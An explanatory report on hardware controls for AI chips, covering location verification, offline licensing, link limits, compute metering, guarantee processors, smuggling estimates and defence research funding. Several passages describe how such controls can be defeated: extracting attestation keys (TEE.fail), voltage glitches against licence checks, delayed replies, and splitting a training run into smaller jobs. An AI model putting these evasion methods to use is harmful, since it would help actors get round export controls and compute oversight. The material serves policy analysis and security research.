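# Defence research funding for hardware controls on AI chips

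## What are hardware controls on AI chips, and what do defence research agencies do?

Hardware controls on AI chips are features built into or around the processors that train and run advanced artificial intelligence. They let a manufacturer, a government or another party check or limit where a chip goes and what it does after it is sold. Several policy groups want US defence research agencies to fund research to make these features reliable. Their main candidate is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense.

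### Chips and the controls on them

An AI chip is a high-performance processor that does the arithmetic for large AI models, usually alongside thousands of others in a data centre. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) from the US company Nvidia, such as the H100. A leading AI developer may train a model on more than 100,000 of them.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the usual reason for governing AI through its hardware in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. A chip is a physical object, so whoever holds it keeps others from using it, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm or dataset can duplicate it and send it around the world. Inspectors can count chips, and sellers can refuse to ship them. The supply chain also depends on a few firms: Nvidia dominates design, TSMC of Taiwan does most of the manufacturing, and the Dutch company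 ASML supplies critical machinery to the factories. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them would barely affect phones, cars or washing machines. Hardware controls do weaken over time, because better chips and algorithms steadily reduce the amount of hardware that a given AI capability requires.

Hardware controls on AI chips are generally called hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs). They are security features in or around a chip that let someone check or limit where or how it is used. Some HEMs would only report information, such as data that helps establish which country a chip is in. Others would enforce limits, for instance by slowing a chip that lacks a valid permit. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington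 think tank, points out that similar mechanisms are already common in other products. Video game makers use them to stop cheating, and Apple puts one in every iPhone.

A device's *root of trust* is the small, protected part that holds its secret keys and on which all its other security checks depend. Someone who extracts those keys can forge whatever relies on them. In an iPhone, for example, a security module called the Secure Enclave holds a secret key, set at the factory, that the phone's ordinary software cannot read. When the phone starts, a small amount of permanent code checks the maker's digital signature on the next piece of software before running it, that software checks the piece after it, and so on up to the operating system. If a thief loads an altered system, the check fails and the phone will not run it.

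*Remote attestation* lets a distant party make the check. That party sends the device a fresh random number. The device computes a digital fingerprint of the software it is running, signs the fingerprint and the number together with its secret key, and sends back the result. The distant party can then confirm that the signature comes from a genuine device and that the fingerprint matches an approved version of the software. The random number prevents the device's owner from changing the software and then replaying an answer from before the change. Google uses a similar system to confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

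A *trusted execution environment* is an isolated area of a processor where a program can run. The rest of the machine, including the operating system, cannot read or alter what is inside, and neither can the machine's administrators. With remote attestation, it would let a data-centre operator prove facts about a computation, such as its size, without handing over the code or data. Nvidia, AMD and Intel already sell chips with many of the features this would need.

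Apple's module mostly defends an iPhone's owner against thieves and malicious software, whereas an export control on an AI chip has to hold against the owner, who may be a government with a laboratory and plenty of time. CNAS notes that commercial security features are not usually built to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the hardware in hand, and much of the proposed research is about fixing this weakness. The same paper also cites the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip as a warning, because it was supposed to increase security but contained a back door through which officials could reach private data.

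### Export controls and smuggling

Policymakers became interested in HEMs largely because of a problem in trade enforcement. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce broadly restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it tightened the restrictions. The US government has since both tightened and loosened the rules. In April 2025 the department started requiring licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the more powerful H200, according to McGuire in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*.

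Export controls apply at the point of export and do not track where a chip goes afterwards. Chip designers often do not sell to the final user. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale is an opportunity to divert it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, relies on trade data, intelligence, industry tips and occasional inspections abroad. Exporters check buyers against the BIS list of banned organisations, but a smuggler can set up a new shell company in days, and investigators may need years to expose it. CNAS describes a smuggler whose shell company in Malaysia ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

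Because officials cannot tell who holds a chip or what it is doing, they restrict whole countries and whole classes of chip, which also affects harmless buyers.

The scale of chip smuggling is uncertain. One figure circulating in late 2026 is that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview by Tavenner (2026) for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites it as "one estimate" without naming the source. The most likely source is *Diversion and resale* (2026), a statistical study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Its central estimate for the two years is 466,000 chips, with a range from 211,000 to almost 1.1 million. An earlier estimate from the newsletter ChinaTalk includes a similar number, 452,000, but this measures the chips' computing power in H100 equivalents.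 ChinaTalk's count of physical chips was 378,000.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China. For the first, its researchers collected indictments and press investigations alleging that about 157,000 chips had been diverted. They lowered this total to account for allegations that may be false and shipments that may never have arrived, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. For the second, they multiplied the likely number of black-market vendors in China by the likely sales of each. The combined estimate was computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100 chips, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

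Both halves involve much guesswork. More than four-fifths of the chips in the export-side database come from two cases: the US prosecution of employees of the server maker Supermicro, and press reporting on Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, of which Nvidia could find about 86,000 at the company's sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. Epoch AI estimates that between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling is detected, a range based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The Chinese-side method follows an earlier one from CNAS (2025), which estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000, so the three published estimates are not independent.

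Customs records provide a separate check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The smuggling also seems to be continuing. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traced restricted Nvidia chips to China through university purchases and transshipment in Southeast Asia. Nvidia has dismissed the smuggling as "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Whether the amount is small depends partly on the comparison. Epoch AI's central estimate is roughly 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, which is small for a company that sells worldwide, but about a third of China's, which is large for a policy aimed at China.

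### The defence research agencies

The United States founded DARPA in 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Its stated mission is to "create and prevent technological surprise". It belongs to the Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. According to DARPA, its budget for 2026 was $4.322 billion, and the president has requested $5.039 billion for 2027. That is a small part of the department's total 2027 request for research, development and testing, which is $343.7 billion according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026).

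DARPA funds outside teams in universities, companies and government laboratories. A programme manager, typically a specialist who stays for less than five years, conceives a programme, sets its milestones and oversees the teams. DARPA said in 2016 that its programmes last three to five years on average. When a programme ends, the agency moves the resources elsewhere. It accepts that many projects will fail. DARPA has long been interested in chips. *How DARPA is tackling long-term microelectronics challenges*, a 2023 C4ISRNET article, describes a family of electronics programmes that began in 2017 with more than $1.5 billion over five years, and a successor for which DARPA planned another $3 billion. The Microsystems Technology Office, whose director spoke for that work in 2023, is no longer among the six technical offices that DARPA lists.

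DARPA aims to show that a technology can work. Others, such as a branch of the armed forces or a company, are supposed to turn it into a product, and this handover is a known weak point. In 2015 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that DARPA assessed its handovers inconsistently and gave its programme managers little training in them, as ExecutiveGov reported. Projects fared better when a military or commercial customer already wanted the technology and when the researchers worked with that customer during the project. This could be a problem for HEMs, because a chip company's customers may not want a feature that could restrict them.

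The Department of Defense set up the Microelectronics Commons in 2023 as a network of eight regional hubs that help researchers turn laboratory designs into chips that a factory can make. Its money comes from the $2 billion that the department received under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises the American semiconductor industry. AI hardware is one of the network's six technology areas, according to *Hub Operations Option Year 3 (OY3)*, a notice from NSTXL, the organisation that publishes the network's calls for projects. The first yearly round of project awards, in September 2024, totalled $270 million, and NSTXL's *Microelectronics Commons Project Year 2 Awards Announced* (2026) reports a second round of over $200 million for 26 projects. Companies take part in the hubs, so results can reach industry through the firms that helped build the prototypes.

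The US government created IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, in the 2000s as a counterpart to DARPA for the intelligence agencies, and modelled it on DARPA. IARPA likewise runs no laboratories. It pays universities and companies to do risky research in programmes that usually last a few years, and it emphasises having separate teams test the results. The research is intended for the intelligence agencies, so a result reaches the commercial market only if it is taken up by a company that did the work or read the published research.

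Officials describe how close such research is to a finished product with *technology readiness levels* (TRLs), a scale from 1 to 9 that NASA devised. At level 1, scientists have observed a basic principle. At level 3, an experiment has shown that the central idea works, and at level 4, the parts work together in a laboratory. Level 6 requires a prototype that works in realistic conditions, and level 9 requires a system that has worked in actual use. Much of DARPA's work is at the lower levels because the agency emphasises proof of concept, while the Commons is meant to take designs through the middle levels.

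A readiness level applies to a technology in a particular setting. A security module may be at level 9 in a phone but much lower in a data-centre chip whose owner is trying to break the module, because nobody has yet shown that it works there. The level also doesn't indicate how hard it will be to reach the next one.

### Funding, requiring and operating a control

People debating HEMs often conflate three acts that different bodies would perform under different powers. The first is funding the research. DARPA can pay a team to design a root of trust that survives physical attack, and can publish the result or offer it to industry, but a research grant does not oblige Nvidia to use the design in its products.

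Requiring the feature would take a law or regulation. Congress has considered a bill, the Chip Security Act, that would make location checks a condition of export. The Commerce Department could also use its licensing powers to encourage adoption. CNAS suggests that the department promise to exempt chips with approved security features from future restrictions, which would give manufacturers a commercial reason to install them.

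Operating the control is continuing work that includes maintaining the servers that query the chips, guarding the keys, deciding who gets a permit and following up when a chip goes missing. The operator could be the manufacturer, BIS or an independent body. Even a perfect location check would only produce leads for someone to investigate. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained, and research funding from the Department of Defense would not ease that constraint.

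A government can also use a control without funding chip research or requiring chip features. Reuters reported that US authorities hid tracking devices in the packaging of selected shipments of AI servers, and sometimes inside the servers (summarised in Crouse, 2025, *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*).

A person can therefore consistently support the research and oppose a legal mandate. The position of O'Gara and colleagues allows for this. They want researchers to produce tools that governments and AI developers can later "choose to use (or not use)", because new hardware takes years to reach production and nobody can design it in a hurry once a need arises. Someone who distrusts the eventual operator may still object to the research, arguing that a mandate becomes much easier to pass once a working design exists.

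## How do the proposed controls work, and how close is each to use?

Most proposals for hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) involve one or more of five controls. Location verification estimates where a chip is. Offline licensing slows or stops a chip that has no valid permit. Link limits make it hard to join many chips into one large system. Metering counts a chip's computation. A guarantee processor sits beside the AI chip and can check and enforce many different rules. Nvidia already offers a form of location verification. The other four exist only as designs, partial prototypes or features of other products.

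### Location verification

The leading method measures how quickly a chip answers a message. The operator first sets up *landmark* servers at known places. As in remote attestation, one of these servers sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip returns it signed with its secret key. The server checks the signature and notes how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the chip is close. The bound is:

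distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

The processing time is how long the chip takes to compute its signature. The division by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways. Suppose the round trip takes 10 milliseconds and the processing time is negligible. Light in a vacuum covers 3,000 km in that time, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km.

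The larger figure is safer, because a smuggler could in principle use a radio link, whose signals travel through air at almost the speed of light. A careful operator also subtracts only the shortest processing time the chip could need, or nothing. If the server subtracts 2 milliseconds but the owner has found a way to produce the signature in 1, the calculated distance limit will be 100 km too small for a signal in fibre.

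One measurement places the chip somewhere within a circle around the server. For example, a chip in a Singapore data centre should respond to a Singapore server within a few milliseconds. If the chip is in Shanghai instead, about 3,800 km away, its response cannot arrive in less than 25 milliseconds. Measurements from several servers give several circles, and the chip must be where they overlap.

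Busy networks and indirect cable routes delay the reply, and an owner can delay it further by holding it back, which makes the chip look farther away than it is. The owner cannot make it look nearer, because the chip cannot sign a random number before receiving it. A fast reply can therefore show that a chip is within a certain distance, as Transformer notes, but a slow reply does not prove that anyone has moved it. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, an owner who manipulates the replies only produces a suspiciously wide area of possible locations. An honest data centre with a poor connection could produce one too, so someone has to investigate.

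All of this assumes that the key is still in the chip. If the owner extracts it, an ordinary computer in Singapore can use it to answer the Singapore server on time while the chip works in Shanghai. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each GPU by characteristics of its hardware instead of a stored key. The method recognised individual GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but the tests were too small to show whether it could tell hundreds of thousands of chips apart.

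Brass and Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, concluded in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that software alone could verify chips' locations in the near future. They estimated that several dozen landmark servers would be enough for a basic system, which would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years, not including the cost of following up suspicious results. They also compared the method with GPS, which is much more precise but easier to fake.

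### CSET's findings and Nvidia's software

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, compares this method with physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and two other kinds of geolocation. Besides timing a chip's replies, an operator can use GPS or infer the chip's position from the networks it connects to. Feldgoise summarised the findings in his interview with Tavenner.

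The CSET team asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. Avellar similarly warns in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a smuggler can stage a video inspection more easily than an in-person one, although in-person inspections are expensive.

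The team compared costs in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies. This strongly supports timed replies, unless the scenarios share a mistaken assumption. The researchers recommend that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria. They see physical inspections as a useful supplement, especially after a location check raises suspicion.

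The same team found serious limits, one of which is precision. CSET puts the accuracy of timed replies at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which relays an account in Tech Times. That is usually enough to identify a country but not a building. A signal in fibre travels 32 km and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even a slight network delay widens the area where the chip could be.

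Location checks also cannot show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, the chips will pass every check. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, a May 2025 article in Tech Policy Press, makes this a central objection. A GPU in Singapore could be running cloud services for a US company, or it could be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The article also argues that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale. That argument looks weaker now that Nvidia's location software is in use, but the objection about remote use still holds.

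CSET therefore treats location checks as a source of leads for investigators and an added cost for smugglers. Feldgoise says that the cost could deter some smuggling but that nobody can know how much.

Nvidia announced its software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their chips across several data centres. On 30 November 2026, the company said that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use it. Customers can use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about a fifth of the number that Epoch AI estimates smugglers took to China in 2024 and 2025.

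The software combines operating data from the servers with measurements of communication delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It relies on signed reports from the chips, which Nvidia supports only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, according to Voltgrid News, so older chips such as the H100 are excluded. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or what will happen to companies that refuse.

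This kind of tool works best with customers who want to show they have followed the rules. A smuggler would not install it. To catch smugglers, Nvidia or BIS would have to know which chips should be reporting and treat missing reports as a warning sign.

The industry has been more sceptical in public than Nvidia's product suggests. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's questions.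 Locating a cooperative customer's chips is clearly possible, but it is much less clear that the method would work against an owner with the skill to extract a key.

### Offline licensing

Under offline licensing, a chip needs a licence to operate, and each licence expires. The chip generates a random number, which its owner passes on to a licensing authority. If the authority approves, it signs a licence containing the number and an allowance, such as a period of time or an amount of computation. The owner loads the licence onto the chip, which checks the signature and the number, then works normally until it has used up the allowance. The random number prevents the owner from using a licence twice or copying it to other chips. The chip never needs an internet connection, because the owner can carry the messages back and forth.

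*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of the technical and policy literature, describes several versions of chip licensing. In one, proposed by the research organisation RAND, a GPU without a valid licence falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. RAND compared the scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that lets customers pay to unlock processor features. Intel's product shows that a chip can check licences, but its customers have much less to gain from breaking the check than a government would.

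The engineer James Petrie has proposed spreading the check across the chip. Thousands of small security blocks would each need a licence and control some essential circuitry, so an attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one. A block would take about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would add 400 million to the H100's 80 billion, or 0.5 per cent. Ansari suspects that the blocks would have to be larger. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that protection against physical attack takes considerable space, and Petrie's estimate leaves little room for it.

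One security advantage of licensing over location verification is that the chip does not have to keep a secret. It holds only the authority's *public* key, which can check signatures but cannot create them, so an attacker gains nothing by reading it. The attacker would instead try to make the chip accept a false licence or skip the check. One way is a *voltage glitch*, in which the attacker briefly disturbs the chip's power supply just as the chip checks a signature. Without suitable protection, the check may then wrongly succeed. The authority's private key is a much more valuable target, because whoever stole it could license every chip.

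Shorter licences cut off smuggled chips sooner, but they also give the authority less time to fix an outage or a mistake before it stops lawful users.

A change to firmware, the low-level code that runs on a device, might add a weaker version of a licensing system to existing chips. Many chips accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer, so this would need the manufacturer's help. A licensing system could also slow a chip instead of switching it off completely. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) simulates four controls on a GPU's memory system that slow AI work in steps, by up to 80 per cent.

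### Limits on links between chips

Developers train a large model by dividing the work among thousands of chips, which have to exchange results. If each chip could communicate quickly with only a few others, a buyer could still use the chips for smaller jobs but would struggle to build a large training cluster.

BIS once asked for comments on a limit of this kind, which would have held a chip's communication with chips outside a pre-authorised group, known as a pod, to less than 1 gigabyte per second. RAND's version, called Fixed Set, is similar. Each chip would hold a list of the chips in its pod. When two chips connected, they would confirm each other's identities. The link would run at full speed if both were on the list and at the restricted speed otherwise. Nvidia's chips already have fast links within a pod, but no chip has the restriction.

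This control would spare buyers from having to keep asking for permission or report what the chips were doing. Its weakness is that developers are learning to train models with much less communication between chips. Ansari cites research in which large-scale training used a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across several continents over ordinary internet connections.

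At two bytes per parameter, a model with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 gigabytes, so sending a full copy at the limit of 1 gigabyte per second would take about 20 seconds. The groups of chips that trained one such model, INTELLECT-1, synchronised once every 38 minutes, so sending copies at that speed would have taken less than 1 per cent of their time. A model with a trillion parameters would need more than half an hour for each copy over a single link, but the chips in a pod could divide the copy among their links and send the parts at the same time.

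It is unclear whether training with so little communication can keep up with the most advanced models. If it cannot, a link limit would still slow a developer at the frontier. But the limit would have to be low enough to prevent such training and high enough for scientists who use the same chips for large simulations. Ansari found no published analysis of where that level would be, and it may not exist. The limit would also do little to restrict the use of an existing model that fits within one pod.

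### Metering computation

Some rules depend on how much computation a developer uses. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts extra obligations on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps in AI computing. Regulators currently rely on developers to report their own totals. A meter in the chip could provide a figure that others can check.

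The meter would count the chip's operations. At intervals, the chip would sign a statement giving its identity, the time and the total so far. A regulator or inspector would add up the totals for a training run and compare the result with the developer's declaration. In a stricter version, the chip would stop when it reached a limit.

Adding up totals across chips is harder than counting the operations on each one. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the peak speed of an H100, would need more than 300 years to reach the EU threshold alone. Ten thousand of them could reach it in 12 days. An inspector can't learn much from a single chip's total, and so has to know which chips worked together and avoid counting the same work twice.

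A developer could also disguise one training run as many smaller ones. RAND researchers pointed out that training BLOOM, an openly available language model, took 5.8 × 10²³ operations and could in theory have appeared as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each.

The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and traffic over its links. Engineers built them to find faults, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. They may be enough for regulating cloud companies that cooperate. A country checking on a rival would need something stronger, such as Petrie's security blocks or a guarantee processor. Ansari cites a review by Barnett and colleagues that found no working prototypes of such on-chip mechanisms.

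A total also doesn't show what the computation was for. *Proof of training* could supplement it. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and records the data used in each interval. An inspector picks a few intervals, repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and checks that it leads to the next copy. In a version by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, the chip's firmware also records digital fingerprints of the copies during training, so that the developer cannot invent a history afterwards. The protocols still need work before an inspector could rely on them.

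Cloud companies can get some evidence of AI training without new hardware. Researchers have used data on power consumption, network traffic and processor activity to identify training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. They have not systematically tested the method on users trying to disguise training.

Even a perfect meter would become less useful over time. Further training typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train the original model, yet it can add important abilities. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or improve results by using more computation when the model answers questions. Someone would have to keep revising the computation threshold, and a threshold low enough to catch small dangerous models would also affect many harmless projects.

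### The guarantee processor

A guarantee processor, the central part of a design called *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* (flexHEG), could do all of the above. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) published the first version of the design in *Interim Report*. Two of the four authors worked at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency that funds high-risk research. ARIA commissioned a longer study, which appeared in 2025.

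In the original design, the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor share a sealed enclosure. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip must pass through the guarantee processor. Suppose a rule caps the size of a training run. The developer sends a program and data to the enclosure. The guarantee processor checks them against the rule, passes them to the AI chip, and keeps a count of the work. It encrypts the results so that only permitted recipients can read them. If the run reaches the cap, the guarantee processor blocks further data and the training stops.

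The guarantee processor can also produce signed statements, which a developer could use to prove that a training run stayed below a certain size, or that it did not use a particular dataset, without handing over the model or the data. The designers want the device to send nothing out without its owner's knowledge, and they think it could work without any outside connection.

The guarantee processor runs ordinary software, so its rules can change. An update would take effect only if enough of a fixed group of parties had signed it, for example five out of seven. To keep every chip up to date, the processor could block a chip that had not installed an update within, say, three months. The parties could then keep adding restrictions that owners would have to accept. To guard against this, the designers suggest that owners could always go back to a permanently approved set of rules, which might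 only limit how many chips work together.

The type of enclosure needed depends on what the chips' owner is promising. If a developer only wants to prove what its chips have done, a tamper-evident enclosure is enough, because inspectors can later discover that someone has opened it. A promise about future use requires a tamper-responsive enclosure, which disables the chip before anyone can remove the controls, because a country that openly abandons an agreement will not care about leaving evidence.

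Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, of the longer study, looked at how to build the system quickly. They describe four approaches:

- **Integrated hardware.** The manufacturer builds the guarantee processor into the AI chip or its circuit board. This gives the best security, but it takes years and does nothing for existing chips.
- **Retrofitted hardware.** Another company adds a device to existing equipment. This is faster, but an attacker may find it easier to separate the device from the chip.
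- **Firmware.** The manufacturer reprograms components that are already there. Outsiders would find it hard to confirm that firmware on a proprietary chip does what it should, and some chips are open to voltage glitches.
- **Software.** A program on the server's main processor does the checking inside a trusted execution environment. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are developing systems like this to record how a model was trained. It is the easiest approach for outsiders, but it relies on the limited security of existing hardware.

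Their preferred design, which they call an *interlock*, places the guarantee processor directly in the path of the AI chip's data. It could do this by replacing the network interface controller, which connects the chip to the rest of the cluster. The interlock would not depend on the AI chip's internal workings being trustworthy. It might also be possible to build one without Nvidia's help, which matters because a research agency cannot order Nvidia to cooperate.

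Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build before 2030. But they estimated that manufacturers would need one to four years to add integrated hardware to the leading chips, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Together that is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so even if manufacturers had started when the study came out in April 2025, the process would have lasted until at least the end of 2028. Only retrofits, firmware and software could come close to the 2027 goal, and all three are less secure than integrated hardware.

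Cost and speed are also uncertain. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers would tolerate cost increases of 1 to 2 per cent in typical cases, 5 per cent if regulations demanded it, and 20 per cent with high-level support. AI chips exchange data extremely fast, and a processor that inspects all of it could slow them down. Ansari found no published work on how large the slowdown would be.

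The 2024 team was building a demonstration from standard parts for less than $5,000 per unit, but did not intend it to meet the full security requirements. The designers were "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but unsure how secure it would be and so which agreements it could support.

### How mature the mechanisms are

Ansari's review covers 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Several of them, such as export controls and inspections of data centres, need no changes to chips. The review rates each on a four-point scale based on technology readiness levels:

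- *Currently deployable* (levels 7 to 9) means that production systems or functional prototypes exist.
- *Near-term* (levels 4 to 6) means that engineers could build the mechanism without fundamental research.
- *Requires R&D* (levels 2 and 3) means that it is plausible but has no working prototype.
- *Speculative* (level 1) means that it is an idea without a clear way to build it.

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms most needed to verify an international treaty are the least mature. Metering, proof of training and hardware off-switches all require R&D, while most of the deployable mechanisms are administrative or only monitor what companies do. A national regulator can do a lot with those because it can demand records from a cloud company and punish it for lying, but a country in a treaty has no such power over a rival. Physical inspection is an exception, since it is already possible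 and has a long history in arms control, but inspectors cannot watch every data centre all the time.

Ansari based these ratings on published documents, not tests, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. Some already look too cautious. Ansari lists software-based location checks as near-term, although Nvidia has since reported that its tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Ansari rates remote attestation as near-term where it builds on existing commercial features, but as requiring R&D where it has to resist a government with physical access to the chip.

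Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If they started at the end of 2026, metering would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. All hardware controls depend on only a few companies being able to make advanced chips. If China or others learn to make comparable chips in the meantime, the controls could arrive too late to cover them.

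In the table below, "engineering" means known methods should solve the problem given enough money and effort, and "research" means nobody has yet shown a method that works. The maturity ratings are Ansari's unless the table gives another basis.

| Mechanism | Maturity | Main unsolved problem | Research or engineering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification, cooperative owner | In use, according to Nvidia | Covering older chips and more customers | Engineering |
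| Location verification, hostile owner | Requires R&D | Keeping the key in the chip, or identifying the chip without one | Research |
| Offline licensing | Requires R&D | Stopping the owner from bypassing the licence check | Research; a weaker firmware version needs only engineering |
| Link limits on the chip | Speculative | Finding a limit that blocks large training runs but not ordinary work | Research, which may find that no such limit exists |
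| Metering | Requires R&D | Linking the work of many chips to one training run, using counters that the owner cannot alter | Research |
| Guarantee processor | Requires R&D | Sealing the chip against a government, and inspecting its data without slowing it down | Research for the enclosure; mostly engineering for the speed |

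## What would keep a control working when a hostile state owns the chip?

An export control on AI chips has to withstand attacks by the chip's owner, and most commercial security features are not built to do that. The case for defence research rests mainly on this problem, which armed forces also face when an enemy captures their equipment.

### The limits of confidential computing

*Confidential computing* is the commercial product closest to what a hardware control needs. It uses trusted execution environments to keep a customer's work secret from the company running the data centre. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes Nvidia's current version. The GPU starts in a protected state, and the system encrypts the GPU's links to the server's main processor and to other GPUs. A remote party checks signed reports from both the processor and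 the GPU, and the GPU releases its session keys only if the checks succeed.

This works only if nobody tampers with the hardware, and researchers often assume that in their designs. _PAL*M_ (2026), a system for attesting to properties of large AI models, allows for an attacker who controls all the other software on the machine. But it treats Nvidia's hardware as trustworthy and leaves physical attacks out of scope.

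In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that does not require that condition. By observing the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, they extracted secret keys from the protected environments of both Intel and AMD processors, as SecurityWeek reported. Some of the keys came from fully updated machines that still had trusted status, according to The Hacker News (2025). The researchers also used stolen keys to defeat Nvidia's confidential computing, so that AI work could run unprotected while the remote checks still succeeded, and a regulator relying on those checks would have trusted the machine.

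The attacker also has to control the core of the operating system, as Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. That is hard for a thief in someone else's data centre, but not for the machine's owner.

Two similar attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared a few weeks earlier, against an older type of memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the same class of weakness. The processors encrypt memory *deterministically*, so the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted result until the key changes. Patterns in the encrypted data can therefore reveal secrets. An update cannot fix this, because the encryption is part of the processor's circuitry. But an earlier Intel design for consumer processors resisted this kind of attack by varying the encryption each time it wrote data.

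*TEE Anchor* also points out that machines in closely guarded data centres are safer from physical attack. That should reassure customers of a reputable cloud company, but it doesn't help enforce an export control if the guards work for the attacker.

Some attacks do not require opening the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract a root secret from AMD's Milan server processors. They combined a firmware flaw with weak access controls on the circuits that store the secret. As the title suggests, such a processor can prove that it is up to date and still be insecure.

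All these keys and secrets came from the main processors beside the GPUs, so the attacks do not show that anyone can extract the key inside an Nvidia GPU, which a smuggler would need to fake a location check. But commercial attestation can fail against an owner with modest resources, far fewer than a state has.

### Three threat settings

The protection a control needs depends on who is attacking it, which may be a foreign government or a company evading a regulation. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) distinguishes three settings by how much an attacker will spend and how much it minds being caught.

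In a *minimally adversarial* setting, the attacker spends little and badly wants to avoid discovery. One example is a cloud company that would lose its chip supply if caught cheating. Existing security features, perhaps with new firmware, may be enough here. CNAS suggests adding an early form of operating licence through firmware as an extra precaution for exports to places with a high risk of smuggling.

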